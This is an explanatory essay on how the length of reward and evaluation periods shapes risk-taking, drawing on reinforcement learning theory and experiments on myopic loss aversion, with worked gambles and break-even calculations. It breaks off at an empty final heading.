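# How the length of reward and evaluation periods affects the risks an agent takes

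## What is an accounting period, and when can its length matter?

An accounting period is the stretch of time over which an agent, or whoever oversees it, adds gains and losses together before judging them. The period is one day for a day trader who settles up every evening, and several decades for a saver who looks only at the balance on retirement. Economists have studied how such periods affect investors since the 1990s, and in machine learning someone must also choose the period over which a program's rewards count. A short period can make an agent timid, have no effect, or, under some conditions, make it more reckless. People in both fields commonly worry about timidity, where an agent avoids an early loss and so gives up a larger gain later on.

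### Rewards, returns and losses

Most of the exact results come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At every step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, which may be negative. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, and the return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write it in two ways. Without a time limit the return is

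R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

and with a time limit T the sum stops at the reward for step T. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by it. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about a third as much. With γ = 1 delay costs nothing, but an endless sum can then grow without bound, so that setting suits tasks that end.

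*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) describes an episodic task as one that breaks into separate runs, or episodes, with a reset after each. Rewards beyond the reset do not matter, as in a video game. In a continuing task, such as managing an inventory or a portfolio, the interaction continues and every reward counts. Learning to walk could be either kind of task, because a robot's designers may put it back on its feet after each fall and still count the rewards it earns afterwards. Wan and colleagues found that when rewards after a reset counted, the algorithms settled on actions that earned more but led to more frequent resets.

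A risk-neutral agent cares only about the expected total, so it is indifferent between a sure 5 and a coin toss for 10 or nothing. People often are not indifferent. Loss aversion means giving a loss λ times the weight of an equal gain, with λ above 1. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Researchers still dispute the figure, and an average over studies does not give any one person's λ, but 2 is a reasonable round number to work with.

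### Four lengths that people run together

A "short period" can refer to at least four different lengths: how often the agent or its overseer sees results (the reporting interval), how long a decision binds before the agent can change it, how far ahead the agent's objective reaches (the horizon), and the stretch of behaviour on which somebody tests, ranks or selects the agent (the evaluation window). A fund manager might see prices every minute, rebalance once a quarter, invest for clients who retire in thirty years, and lose the job after a bad year. None of these lengths determines the accounting period by itself, since a person who sees results daily can still add them up by the year.

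Experiments on investors long changed two lengths at once, the time between reports of results and the time between decisions. Usually, one group bets round by round and sees each result, while another fixes its bet for three rounds and then sees the three results together. The second group bets more, but this could be because it sees results less often or because it is committed for longer. Bellemare, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Myopic loss aversion*, added a third group that fixed its bet for three rounds but saw every result as it came. They concluded that the reports drive the effect. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2025), in *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion*, varied the two lengths separately in two large studies and concluded that what matters most is how often people may revise their decision. The first conclusion implies that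 advisers should show clients their results less often, and the second that they should let clients trade less often.

A short horizon can also be confused with myopic loss aversion, which is loss aversion applied to results over short periods. *Limited or Biased* (2022), a paper on modelling human investors, gives myopic loss aversion as a typical example of short-sighted behaviour in finance, but then models short-sighted investors by lowering the discount factor γ. A low γ shrinks distant gains and losses alike and gives losses no extra weight. An investor with a low γ and one with a high loss-aversion coefficient λ can make opposite choices, as in a later worked example.

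### Why the length need not matter

Suppose an agent is risk-neutral, does not discount future rewards, and has an objective that covers the whole task. If a run has six steps with rewards R₁ to R₆, scoring it step by step gives R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄ + R₅ + R₆. Scoring it in halves gives (R₁ + R₂ + R₃) + (R₄ + R₅ + R₆), which is the same total. Grouping the rewards doesn't change the total of any run, so it doesn't change the expected total of any policy or how the policies rank. The way the run is divided into periods therefore gives this agent no reason to take more or less risk.

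Rewards can also be moved to different steps within a run. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) takes tasks that give a reward only at the end and redistributes that reward to the earlier steps that contributed to it. The paper proves that the optimal policies stay the same as long as every complete run keeps its undiscounted total. In its example, the owner of a business that repairs and sells pocket watches knows the average delivery cost and can record it at the time of the repair, without changing whether the repair is profitable.

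The indifference depends on the objective covering the whole task, which means the agent has to maximise the total across all periods. If it maximises only the current period's total, it in effect has a cut-off at the end of each period, and it is no longer indifferent.

The result also covers only which policy is best, and the length of the reporting interval can still affect how much reward an agent gives up while learning that policy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divided each episode into m equal segments and gave the agent one report per segment. The goal was always the expected total reward for the whole episode, so only the reporting interval varied. When each report gave the sum of the segment's rewards, with some noise, the number of segments hardly affected how much reward the agent gave up while learning. When each report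 was only a thumbs up or a thumbs down, the number of segments had a large effect. The bound on the reward given up then contains the factor exp(H·r/2m), where H is the length of the episode and r is the largest possible reward per step. For an episode of 20 steps with r = 1, the factor is about 22,000 with one report and 2.7 with ten.

The reason is that a long segment can accumulate a total, good or bad, so large that the verdict is nearly certain in advance and hardly depends on any one action. Du and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended both findings to tasks with very many states. An agent that gets rare, crude reports may therefore behave badly for a long time, even though its objective gives it no reason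 to be timid or bold.

### One gamble, several answers

Four things can remove the indifference. The scoring rule may weigh losses and gains unequally. Discounting may reduce the weight of later gains and losses, or a cut-off may exclude them. Finally, whoever judges the agent, or the agent itself while it learns, may have seen too few results to know the expected total.

A small gamble illustrates each of them. The agent can pay 3 now to receive either 10 or 0, with equal probability, at the next step. The expected receipt is 5, so the expected gain is 2, compared with 0 for refusing. A risk-neutral agent that doesn't discount future rewards accepts, whether it counts the two steps as one accounting period or two.

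If the agent counts losses double, the accounting period alone changes its choice. With step-by-step scoring, the payment of 3 counts as −6 and the next step is worth 5 on average, for a total of −1, so the agent refuses. With whole-run scoring, the outcomes are a gain of 7 or a loss of 3. Half of 7 is 3.5 and half of the doubled loss is 3, which leaves 0.5, so the agent accepts. The agent accepts under step-by-step scoring when λ is below 5/3, and under whole-run scoring when λ is below 7/3, so the period changes the choice only when λ is between about 1.67 and 2.33. The entire interval that Brown and colleagues report falls inside that range, but this is a coincidence of the numbers in the example. A larger prize or a smaller stake would move the range.

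Scoring rules other than loss aversion can also have this effect. Du and colleagues contrast their own goal with an earlier one, in which the agent maximises the probability of a thumbs up instead of the underlying reward. They calculate that probability with an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the total reward the verdict covers. With one verdict on the whole run, the agent accepts the gamble, because accepting gives a 0.52 probability of a thumbs up and refusing gives 0.50. With a verdict on each step, the agent refuses, because accepting earns 0.80 thumbs up on average and refusing earns 1.00. The length of the period can matter under any rule that applies a nonlinear function to each period's total before adding the results.

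With discounting, the gamble is worth −3 + 5γ, so the agent accepts only if γ exceeds 0.6. If the agent instead books the payment and the receipt together at the second step, both are discounted by the same factor, and it accepts at any γ above 0. Longer accounting periods can thus change a discounting agent's choice by changing the dates at which entries are booked.

If the accounting period ends after the first step, it includes only the −3, and the agent refuses. Too little data causes a different problem, which is that an overseer may misjudge an agent that accepts. An overseer who watches a single run sees a loss half the time, but over three runs the combined result is negative only one time in eight.

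Several of these agents refuse the same gamble for different reasons, and we can tell them apart only by changing the gamble. The table adds an agent that dislikes variable outcomes. Its score is the expected total minus a tenth of the variance of the total. Each agent accepts when its score is above zero. In the original gamble the variance is 25, so the new agent's score is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and it refuses.

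| Agent | Pay 3, then get 10 or 0 | Pay 3, then get a sure 5 | Pay 3 and get 10 or 0 in the same step | Get 3, then pay 10 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, whole run | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Dislikes variable totals | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Losses double, step by step | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −7 |
| Discounts with γ = 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cut-off after the first step | −3 | −3 | 2 | 3 |

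If a sure 5 replaces the coin toss, only the agent that dislikes variable totals switches from refusing to accepting. The loss-averse agent that scores each step separately still refuses. It appears to avoid risk, but in this gamble it is refusing the early cost, since the coin toss itself contains no loss. Scoring the whole run makes loss aversion behave much more like a dislike of variable outcomes. For example, a loss-averse agent with λ = 2.5 that scores the whole run refuses the original gamble, which it values at 3.5 − 3.75 = −0.25, but accepts the version with the sure 5.

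The deal in the last column has an expected loss of 2, but the discounting agent and the agent with the cut-off both take it. The loss-averse agent does not. Short-sighted agents look reckless when the cost comes last, although they look cautious when it comes first. Pardo and colleagues similarly point out that agents with a fixed time limit may learn to take riskier actions as the limit approaches, because their objective excludes anything that happens after it.

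Discounting and a cut-off give the same answers throughout the table, but they are different faults. If the prize in the original gamble rises from 10 to 20, the agent with γ = 0.5 accepts, because it values the gamble at −3 + 5 = 2. The agent with the cut-off refuses however large the prize is, because the prize comes after the cut-off and is not counted. Moving the cut-off one step later would make that agent accept, but would not help the agent that doubles its losses step by step.

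Refusing the gamble may also be correct. Suppose that paying 3 carries a 5 percent risk of exhausting the agent's funds, which would prevent it from earning 60 later. That risk adds an expected loss of 3 to a gamble with an expected gain of 2, so a risk-neutral agent refuses. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) describes such agents, which maximise only their expected discounted return but act as though they were loss-averse when they are close to an irreversible catastrophe. An observer who knew about the 3 and the 10 but not the 60 would probably attribute the refusal to loss aversion, and might try to correct it by lengthening the accounting period.

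## Why would a loss-averse agent take less risk when it checks results more often?

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered some colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets. Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, reports the man's reason, that he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", and argues that his two answers contradict each other. Benartzi and Thaler (1993), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, used the same two answers to explain why shares pay so much more than bonds.

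Benartzi and Thaler suppose that the colleague weighs losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains. One toss, with equal chances of winning 200 and losing 100, is then worth 100 − 125 = −25 to him, so he refuses. Two tosses give a gain of 400 a quarter of the time, a gain of 100 half the time and a loss of 200 a quarter of the time. Together they are worth 100 + 50 − 125 = 25, so he accepts. If he counted his gain or loss after each toss, the same two bets would be worth −50. Benartzi and Thaler remark that he would take two or more bets as long as he didn't have to watch them being played.

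Adding the tosses together helps because a win can cancel a loss. When one toss wins and the other loses, a gain of 200 and a loss of 100 become a single gain of 100. The sum removes 100 from the gains and 100 from the losses, which makes no difference in money, but the colleague had counted the loss at 2.5 times its size. For any gamble,

value = expected total − (λ − 1) × expected loss

where the expected loss is the average loss per accounting period, counting a period that ends in a gain as zero. A longer period leaves the expected total of a fixed plan unchanged. It can only reduce the expected loss or leave it alone, since the net loss over two periods is never larger than the two separate losses combined. An agent with λ above 1 and no other distortion therefore never likes a plan less for scoring it over a longer period. It also never accepts a gamble with a negative expected total,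 whatever the period.

To explain why frequent checking makes an agent take less risk, the theory has to assume that the agent counts the result at each check as a separate gain or loss, because an agent can watch every coin toss and still judge only the final total.

### From a coin toss to the stock market

Benartzi and Thaler wanted to explain the equity premium, the extra return that shares earn over safe investments. Since 1926, American shares had returned about 7 percent a year after inflation, and short-term government debt less than 1 percent. Ordinary risk aversion could explain the gap only if investors were so averse to risk that they considered an even chance of consuming $100,000 or $50,000 no better than a certain $51,209.

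Their alternative combines loss aversion with frequent accounting. The accounting period, which they call the evaluation period, can be far shorter than the investor's horizon. For example, a saver thirty years from retirement may feel the gains and losses in every quarterly letter from the fund.

They set λ at 2.25, an estimate by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and calculated how often an investor with that λ would have to check results to find shares and bonds equally attractive. For each period length from one month to eighteen, they drew 10,000 samples of returns from monthly records for 1926 to 1990. The answer was every 9 to 12 months, depending on whether they compared shares with bonds or with treasury bills and whether they adjusted for inflation. They preferred the comparison with bonds before inflation, which gave 11 to 12 months. By the same calculation, an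 investor who checked yearly would do best with about half the portfolio in shares. An even split was in fact the most common choice in the main American university pension plan.

Benartzi and Thaler calculated that the premium investors demand would fall from 6.5 percent a year with a one-year evaluation period to 4.65 percent with a two-year period, 3.0 percent with a five-year period and 1.4 percent with a twenty-year period. They called the difference between the first and last figures "the price of excessive vigilance".

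The authors did not observe how often investors evaluated their returns. They took λ from earlier work and solved for the evaluation period that would fit the equity premium. A year is plausible, since people file taxes and receive their most complete reports annually, but other combinations of λ and evaluation period also fit. The calculation also included the curved value function and distorted probabilities from Tversky and Kahneman's theory. Without those, a λ of 2.25 implies a period of 8 months, and a period of 12 months requires a λ of 2.77. The match with the premium is therefore evidence that the theory is plausible, but much weaker evidence for either number alone.

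The loss-averse person may not own the money. Pension funds can wait for decades, but their managers must report regularly and don't expect to keep the job that long, so a manager can lose more from one bad year than they would gain from a good decade. Universities and foundations often tie their spending to a moving average of the endowment's value over five years or less, and a fall in share prices may force them to cut programmes. Some of their caution is then a response to real harm, which a longer accounting period would only hide.

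### How large can λ be?

The break-even λ is the largest weight on losses at which an agent still accepts a gamble. For Samuelson's bet, it is 2 for one toss and 3 for the combined result of two tosses. The gamble that most later experiments have used comes from *An experiment on risk taking and evaluation periods* (Gneezy and Potters, 1997). It has a 1/3 chance of a profit of 2.5 times the stake and a 2/3 chance of losing the stake. With a stake of 1, the expected profit is 2.5/3 − 2/3 = 1/6.

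For a single round, the expected gain is 2.5/3 and the expected loss 2/3. The agent accepts if 2.5/3 exceeds λ × 2/3, that is, if λ is below 1.25. A block of three rounds has four possible results:

| Wins in three rounds | Chance | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/27 | −3 |
| 1 | 12/27 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 6/27 | +4 |
| 3 | 1/27 | +7.5 |

The expected gain is (12 × 0.5 + 6 × 4 + 7.5)/27 = 37.5/27, and the expected loss is 8 × 3/27 = 24/27. The break-even λ is 37.5/24, or about 1.56. A block with one win and two losses is a net gain, so the agent doesn't count the two losses it would have counted if it had evaluated each round separately.

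In this plain form, the theory predicts a difference between the two ways of scoring only for people with a λ between 1.25 and 1.56. Brown and colleagues found an average λ of about 2. Someone with that λ should refuse the single round, the block of three, and even a block of six, which has a break-even of 1.84, but accept a block of seven, which has a break-even of 2.04. If a typical person does bet more when results come in threes, either λ must be lower for such small bets or something beyond a simple double weight on losses must affect the choice.

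An investment can have many possible results per period, so a general formula is more convenient. If the results of successive periods are independent and normally distributed, the mean over n periods is n times the one-period mean, but the standard deviation is only √n times the one-period standard deviation. The ratio of mean to standard deviation, s, is therefore proportional to √n.

Write the result for one accounting period as m + dZ, where m is the mean, d the standard deviation and Z a standard normal variable, so that s = m/d. The result is a gain whenever Z is above −s. This happens with probability Φ(s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the mean contributes mΦ(s) to the expected gain. The average of Z over those same cases, counting the others as zero, is φ(s), the height of the bell curve at s. Hence

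expected gain = d × [φ(s) + sΦ(s)]

The expected loss is the expected gain minus the mean, which comes to d × [φ(s) − sΦ(−s)]. At the break-even point λ times the expected loss equals the expected gain, and d cancels:

break-even λ = [φ(s) + sΦ(s)] / [φ(s) − sΦ(−s)]

The table applies the formula to an asset whose mean yearly return above a safe investment is 0.3 times its yearly standard deviation. This is roughly true of shares. Benartzi and Thaler use the example of an asset that beats the safe one by an average of 7 points a year with a standard deviation of 20 points, a ratio of 0.35.

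| Accounting period | s | Chance of a loss | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trading day | 0.019 | 49% | 1.05 |
| One month | 0.087 | 47% | 1.24 |
| One year | 0.30 | 38% | 2.1 |
| Five years | 0.67 | 25% | 5.5 |

As the period shrinks towards zero, the break-even λ falls towards 1, so an agent that evaluated its results continuously would refuse the asset if it had any loss aversion. An agent with λ = 2.25 begins to accept the asset when the period is long enough for s to reach about 0.32. This period is 14 months if the yearly ratio is 0.3 and 10 months if it is 0.35, close to what Benartzi and Thaler found using the actual records.

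The square-root rule assumes that each month's result is independent of the others. A longer period helps less if bad months tend to follow bad months, because the spread then grows faster than √n, and it helps more if losses tend to reverse.

### Was the colleague wrong?

Samuelson thought the mistake was accepting the hundred bets. He assumed that a rational person assigns a utility to each level of final wealth and maximises average utility. Suppose such a person would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could produce, from $10,000 below their present wealth to $20,000 above it. Whatever happened in the first 99 tosses, they would rather skip the last one, so they would prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, they would prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to no bets at all.

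The colleague had felt virtually sure of coming out ahead, and the chance of being behind after a hundred tosses is indeed only about 1 in 2,300. But the loss could then be very large, and Samuelson objected that a small probability of losing is not enough to decide whether to take the bet. Someone who always picked the option more likely to leave them better off would accept a 51 percent chance of winning a million dollars against a 49 percent chance of losing a million. This preference for probable gains could also explain investors' behaviour without loss aversion. *Why does myopia decrease the willingness to invest?* (Zeisberger, Langer and Weber, 2012) describes an experiment designed to separate the two explanations, and its results favoured loss aversion.

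The theorem is correct, but it makes the demanding assumption that a person refuses Samuelson's bet at every level of wealth. If each extra dollar matters a little less to this person than the one before, the value of another dollar must at least halve with every $300 they gain. After gaining $3,000, they would value a dollar at most about a thousandth as much. They would also have to refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $600 or winning any sum, however large. Hardly anybody is like that, so people who refuse Samuelson's bet today either would accept it at some other level of wealth or do not judge it by their final wealth.

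In the first case the colleague's answers may be consistent. Suppose he has λ = 2.5 and measures every gain and loss from his wealth at lunch. If he wins the first toss he is 200 up, and a second toss would leave him with a gain either way, so he wants to play. If he loses he is 100 down, which he values at −250. Another toss would bring him to +100 or −200, worth 50 − 250 = −200 on average, which is better than −250, so he wants to play then too. He therefore refuses one toss by itself but accepts two, and Samuelson's premise fails. Samuelson noticed that a person's utility might have a corner at present wealth, but dismissed the point as a quibble. He also warned in a footnote that a long series could be worth accepting if the single toss became acceptable at higher wealth.

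The investors in Benartzi and Thaler's account belong to the second case, because they reset the starting point each time they evaluate their results. They would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth but accept the series, and no utility function over final wealth can produce both choices. Samuelson was right that one of the choices has to change, but his theorem doesn't determine which, because accepting the single bets would also restore consistency. I see little reason for a person with savings to turn down an expected gain of $50 a hundred times, but for someone near subsistence, a possible loss of $10,000 is a good reason to refuse the series.

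Samuelson thought the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2. These have an expected gain of $50 and a standard deviation of $15, while a hundred full-size bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $1,500. The ratio s is 3.3 for both series, compared with 0.33 for a single full-size bet. A plain loss-averse agent responds to the shape of a gamble and ignores its size, so it accepts both series for the same reason. But only the small bets are safer in dollars than the single full-size bet, because they divide its risk into parts instead of adding more risks. An investor who holds shares for twenty years instead of one is adding risks, as in the full-size series.

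### When a short period makes a gamble look better

A longer period is certain never to hurt only if the agent values gains and losses each in proportion to their size and uses the true probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory drops both assumptions. In their estimates, people feel a gain or loss roughly in proportion to its size raised to the power 0.88, so a gain of $45 feels 2.6 times as large as one of $15. People also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

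Langer and Weber (2005), in *Myopic prospect theory vs. myopic loss aversion*, showed that with these features a short evaluation period can make some gambles more attractive. Haisley, Mostafa and Loewenstein (2008), in *Myopic risk-seeking*, cite a gamble from those experiments with a 90 percent chance of gaining $15 and a 10 percent chance of losing $100. It resembles a loan to a risky borrower, which usually brings a modest gain but occasionally a large loss. Over three rounds, the chance of ending with a loss rises from 10 to 27 percent, because one loss outweighs two gains. By contrast, in the gamble of Gneezy and Potters, the chance of a loss falls from 67 to 30 percent over three rounds.

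The next table gives the break-even λ for both gambles with straight-line values, with the curve, and with the curve plus Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights.

| Gamble and assumptions | One round | Three rounds together |
|---|---|---|
| Gneezy and Potters, straight lines | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Gneezy and Potters, curved values | 1.12 | 1.56 |
| Gneezy and Potters, curve and weights | 1.33 | 1.66 |
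| Langer and Weber, straight lines | 1.35 | 1.47 |
| Langer and Weber, curved values | 1.70 | 1.59 |
| Langer and Weber, curve and weights | 0.79 | 0.89 |

With curved values but no probability weights, an agent with λ = 1.65 accepts the loan-like gamble one round at a time but refuses three rounds together. The curve shrinks the single $100 loss more than the single $15 gain, and it also shrinks the larger gain from three good rounds. Adding the probability weights restores the usual pattern, in which the agent takes less risk when it checks more often, because it then overweights the 10 percent chance of a loss even in one round. The reversal is therefore possible, but it depends on the gamble and on how the particular person distorts values and probabilities.

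Lottery tickets are a second case in which a shorter period encourages risk, but for a different reason. Under Tversky and Kahneman's weights, people treat a 0.1 percent chance of winning as 1.45 percent and a 0.2 percent chance as 2.18 percent, so a second ticket adds only half as much apparent chance as the first for the same price. Haisley and colleagues add that people barely notice spending one dollar but do notice spending five. Both effects favour buying tickets one at a time, as people in their experiments tended to do. This is a bad risk, because players of American state lotteries lose about 47 cents per dollar on average.

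The effect can also reverse without curves or weights, if λ is below 1. The agent then minds losses less than it enjoys equal gains, so cancelling one against the other makes a gamble less attractive. With λ = 0.8, an even chance of winning 100 or losing 120 is worth 50 − 48 = 2, so the agent accepts. Two such bets added together are worth 50 − 56 = −6, so it refuses. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,000 people representative of the American population and found that around half would accept gambles with a possible loss and a negative expected total. Earlier studies, mostly of students and other laboratory volunteers, had put the loss-averse share at 70 to 90 percent. If the newer figure is right, checking results more often should make many people take more risk.

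It is hard to predict which people will take less risk when they check results more often, because λ is difficult to measure. The common method is to offer someone a series of even-chance gambles and record which ones they accept. Walasek and Stewart showed that this method cannot reliably recover a person's λ, even from thousands of choices. A test using Gneezy and Potters' gamble would need to distinguish a λ of 1.2 from one of 1.4.

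## Do people take less risk when results are reported more often?

Researchers can test the theory without measuring anyone's λ by randomly assigning people to short or long periods and comparing how much they invest. Gneezy and Potters did this with 84 Dutch students in *An experiment on risk taking and evaluation periods*. In each of nine rounds, the students received a small sum and could stake any part of it on the gamble from the previous section. Students who bet and saw results one round at a time staked 50.5 percent of their money on average, compared with 67.4 percent for those who bet and saw results three rounds at a time.

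In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking*, Thaler, Tversky and colleagues (1997) had 80 Berkeley students divide a portfolio between a bond-like fund and a share-like fund over 200 periods. The students weren't told the odds and had to learn from the returns. Those who decided every period ended up with about 41 percent in the share-like fund, compared with about 70 percent for those who decided once every eight periods, described as yearly. Students who decided only once every 40 periods did not put more into the share-like fund than the yearly group.

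A fourth group also decided every period, but the researchers added enough to all the returns that neither fund ever lost money. These students put about 72 percent in the share-like fund. Frequent decisions therefore made people cautious only when they saw losses. Noisy returns alone can't easily explain the caution, because the fourth group's returns varied just as much.

Two experiments found that professional traders also take less risk when they see results more often. In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Haigh and List (2005) gave Gneezy and Potters' task to 54 traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 students, and the traders showed the effect more strongly. In *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016) studied traders doing their normal work, who did not know they were in an experiment. Some saw prices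 continuously and others only every few hours. Those who saw prices less often invested 33 percent more in risky assets and earned 53 percent higher profits. According to an account from the Behavioral Science & Policy Association, all earlier attempts to measure the effect had been made in laboratories.

In *Evaluation Periods and Asset Prices in a Market Experiment*, Gneezy, Kapteyn and Potters (2003) had participants trade a risky asset with each other. Its price was significantly higher when participants received less frequent reports and could change their holdings less often. This suggests that trading by bolder participants did not fully cancel out the effect of cautious ones on prices.

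### A year with real funds

Most of this evidence comes from sessions of an hour or less, using a gamble that loses the whole stake two times in three. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk Taking?*, studied a setting closer to ordinary saving. In 2008 they gave 597 American adults $325 each to divide among four real mutual funds, and a year later paid them whatever their portfolios were worth. They paid half the participants to look at their weekly returns once a week and the other half to look at their half-yearly returns every six months. Everyone could change their portfolio at any time.

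Both groups initially put about 66 percent of their money in shares. Beshears and colleagues estimated that expecting half-yearly instead of weekly reports lowered that figure by 0.03 percentage points, and their 95 percent confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 3.6 points. The initial choice is a reasonable test because people in the laboratory experiments who expected frequent reports bet less from the first round. The groups also did not differ significantly later in the year, or among the 47 percent of participants who had refused an even chance of winning $8 or losing $5 and were presumably the most loss-averse.

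However, members of the half-yearly group logged in 18 times over the year, about once every three weeks, compared with 61 times for the weekly group. For an asset like shares, the break-even λ is about 1.1 with weekly accounting, 1.2 with three-weekly and 1.7 with half-yearly. If participants judged their results whenever they logged in, and expected to do so when they chose their funds, the theory predicts hardly any difference between these groups. The experiment is better evidence about what a financial firm could achieve by sending fewer reports, since its clients can also check their results whenever they like.

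The year-long study changed too many things at once to show why the effect had vanished, so Beshears and colleagues ran a second experiment in 2013 that started from Gneezy and Potters' design and altered it step by step. With the original gamble, participants who committed for three rounds and saw three results together bet 15.8 points more, close to the original 16.9. When the researchers scaled the returns down to a gain of 25 percent or a loss of 10 percent, the effect disappeared. The estimate was −7.8 points in the first wave of participants and positive in the second, neither significant. The effect was also absent when the gamble used historical US stock market returns. When a week passed between rounds, it was absent even with the original gamble.

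Beshears and colleagues suggest that the original gamble is unusually easy to evaluate in groups of three rounds. Three rounds bring one win and two losses on average, and a losing bet returns nothing, so people can easily see that three $1 bets return $3.50 on average. The calculation is harder when the gains and losses are smaller. By this account, people bet more because grouping the rounds in threes made it obvious that the gamble was favorable, and loss aversion explains little of the effect.

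### A larger test of the same change

In *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024) tested the same modifications separately on 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria. In each of six conditions, half the students bet round by round and half committed to a bet for three rounds. The chance of a gain was always one third. The table shows how much more of their money the committed students invested. The last column expresses this gap as d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation across people.

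| Return per round | Rounds | Balance carried over? | Extra share invested | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +250% or −100% | 9 | No | 11.5 points | 0.45 |
| +230% or −90% | 9 | No | 9.9 points | 0.36 |
| +25% or −10% | 9 | No | 7.2 points | 0.27 |
| +25% or −10% | 9 | Yes | 7.8 points | 0.28 |
| +25% or −10% | 30 | No | 7.6 points | 0.29 |
| +25% or −10% | 30 | Yes | 12.0 points | 0.42 |

All six gaps are statistically significant. Schwaiger and colleagues also analysed the data in 13,824 ways, varying whom they excluded and which statistical model they used, and the effect was significant in 99.8 percent of them. In the last row, which is the most realistic condition, the asset returns 1.67 percent per round on average, so investing an extra 12 percentage points in every round would raise expected final wealth by about 6 percent over 30 rounds.

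The fourth row uses the same returns as the scaled-down gamble of Beshears and colleagues and also lets the balance carry over. Schwaiger and colleagues conclude that the earlier null result was probably a false negative. The sample size supports this conclusion. Beshears and colleagues had about 80 people per group in that condition, even with both waves combined, so their experiment would detect a true effect of d = 0.28 only about 40 percent of the time.

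The larger study doesn't refute the year-long one, because the two differed in many other ways. Participants in the year-long study chose among four funds with familiar names instead of between cash and one asset with known odds, and they waited months for the outcome. Most were not students, and they had $325 at stake, while the students in the larger study typically earned about €2.50 for ten minutes' work. The year-long study also varied four kinds of information at once, which may have interfered with each other. Schwaiger and colleagues mention most of these differences but think the payments and the choice of participants are unlikely to matter. The delay is perhaps the most important untested difference. Someone who waits a week for each result may not experience three results as a series, and nobody has repeated that part of the 2013 experiment with a large sample.

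Schwaiger and colleagues showed that the effect doesn't require a gamble in which losing bets return nothing, which weakens the explanation based on easy arithmetic. But they kept the one-third chance of a gain, so a block of three rounds still had a whole number of expected wins. In *Do MTurkers Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Schwaiger and Hueber (2021) tested 937 online workers and gave some of them an even chance of winning or losing. With even odds the effect was absent, as the arithmetic explanation predicts. But loss aversion predicts much the same result, because with even odds and the original returns the break-even λ is 2.5 even for a single round, so most people should accept the gamble however often they evaluate it.

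With the original odds, Schwaiger and Hueber found the effect only among the more attentive workers. Larger studies have generally found smaller effects. Schwaiger and colleagues calculate an effect size of d = 0.64 for Gneezy and Potters' 84 students, but 0.15 for the 937 online workers and 0.28 for another sample of 894 people. Small studies are often published only when they happen to find a large effect, so the early figures are probably too high. A gap of 7 to 12 points is a better estimate for short experiments like these.

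### Seeing results less often or committing for longer?

The standard design changes both the reports and the commitment, but the reports differ less than this suggests. Schwaiger and colleagues showed the committed students the result of every round, in batches of three. If these students took more risk because they had added the results together, something other than the report itself must have led them to add them.

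Bellemare and colleagues concluded that the reports cause the effect, but they had only about 29 people per group. An experiment of that size would detect an effect of d = 0.45 about 40 percent of the time, so it could easily have missed a real effect of commitment.

Fellner and Sutter (2009), in *Causes, Consequences, and Cures of Myopic Loss Aversion*, varied the time between reports and the length of commitments separately over 18 rounds, with about 30 people per group. They found that less frequent reports and longer commitments each increased investment by almost equal amounts. Langer and Weber (2008), in *Does Commitment or Feedback Influence Myopic Loss Aversion?*, found that commitment mattered much more, although their sample was also small. The two large studies from 2025 by Schwaiger and colleagues also found that commitment matters more. Given the sample sizes, this is probably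 correct, but the frequency of reports may still have a small effect.

A plausible reason is that a person who must fix a bet for three rounds has to think about the total over those rounds, while someone who can revise the bet after each round can treat each one as a separate gamble. On this view, people tend to add up gains and losses over the period between decisions, not the period between reports. This would also help to explain the null result of the year-long study, whose participants could trade at any time whichever reports they received. The field experiment with traders is harder to interpret because it varied how often they saw prices, and a trader who gets no new price for hours also has little reason to make a new decision.

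If commitment matters most, sending a client fewer statements may have little effect while the client can still trade every day. Restricting trades would probably work better, but it prevents the client from responding to news or withdrawing money.

People also tend to choose the arrangement that makes them cautious. Fellner and Sutter's participants preferred, on average, shorter commitments and more frequent reports. When the long commitment or the infrequent report was the default, many people stayed with it and invested more. Participants in the year-long study did not seem to mind checking their returns much either, since a payment of $1 was enough to get them to check in 87 percent of weeks.

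### Is loss aversion the cause?

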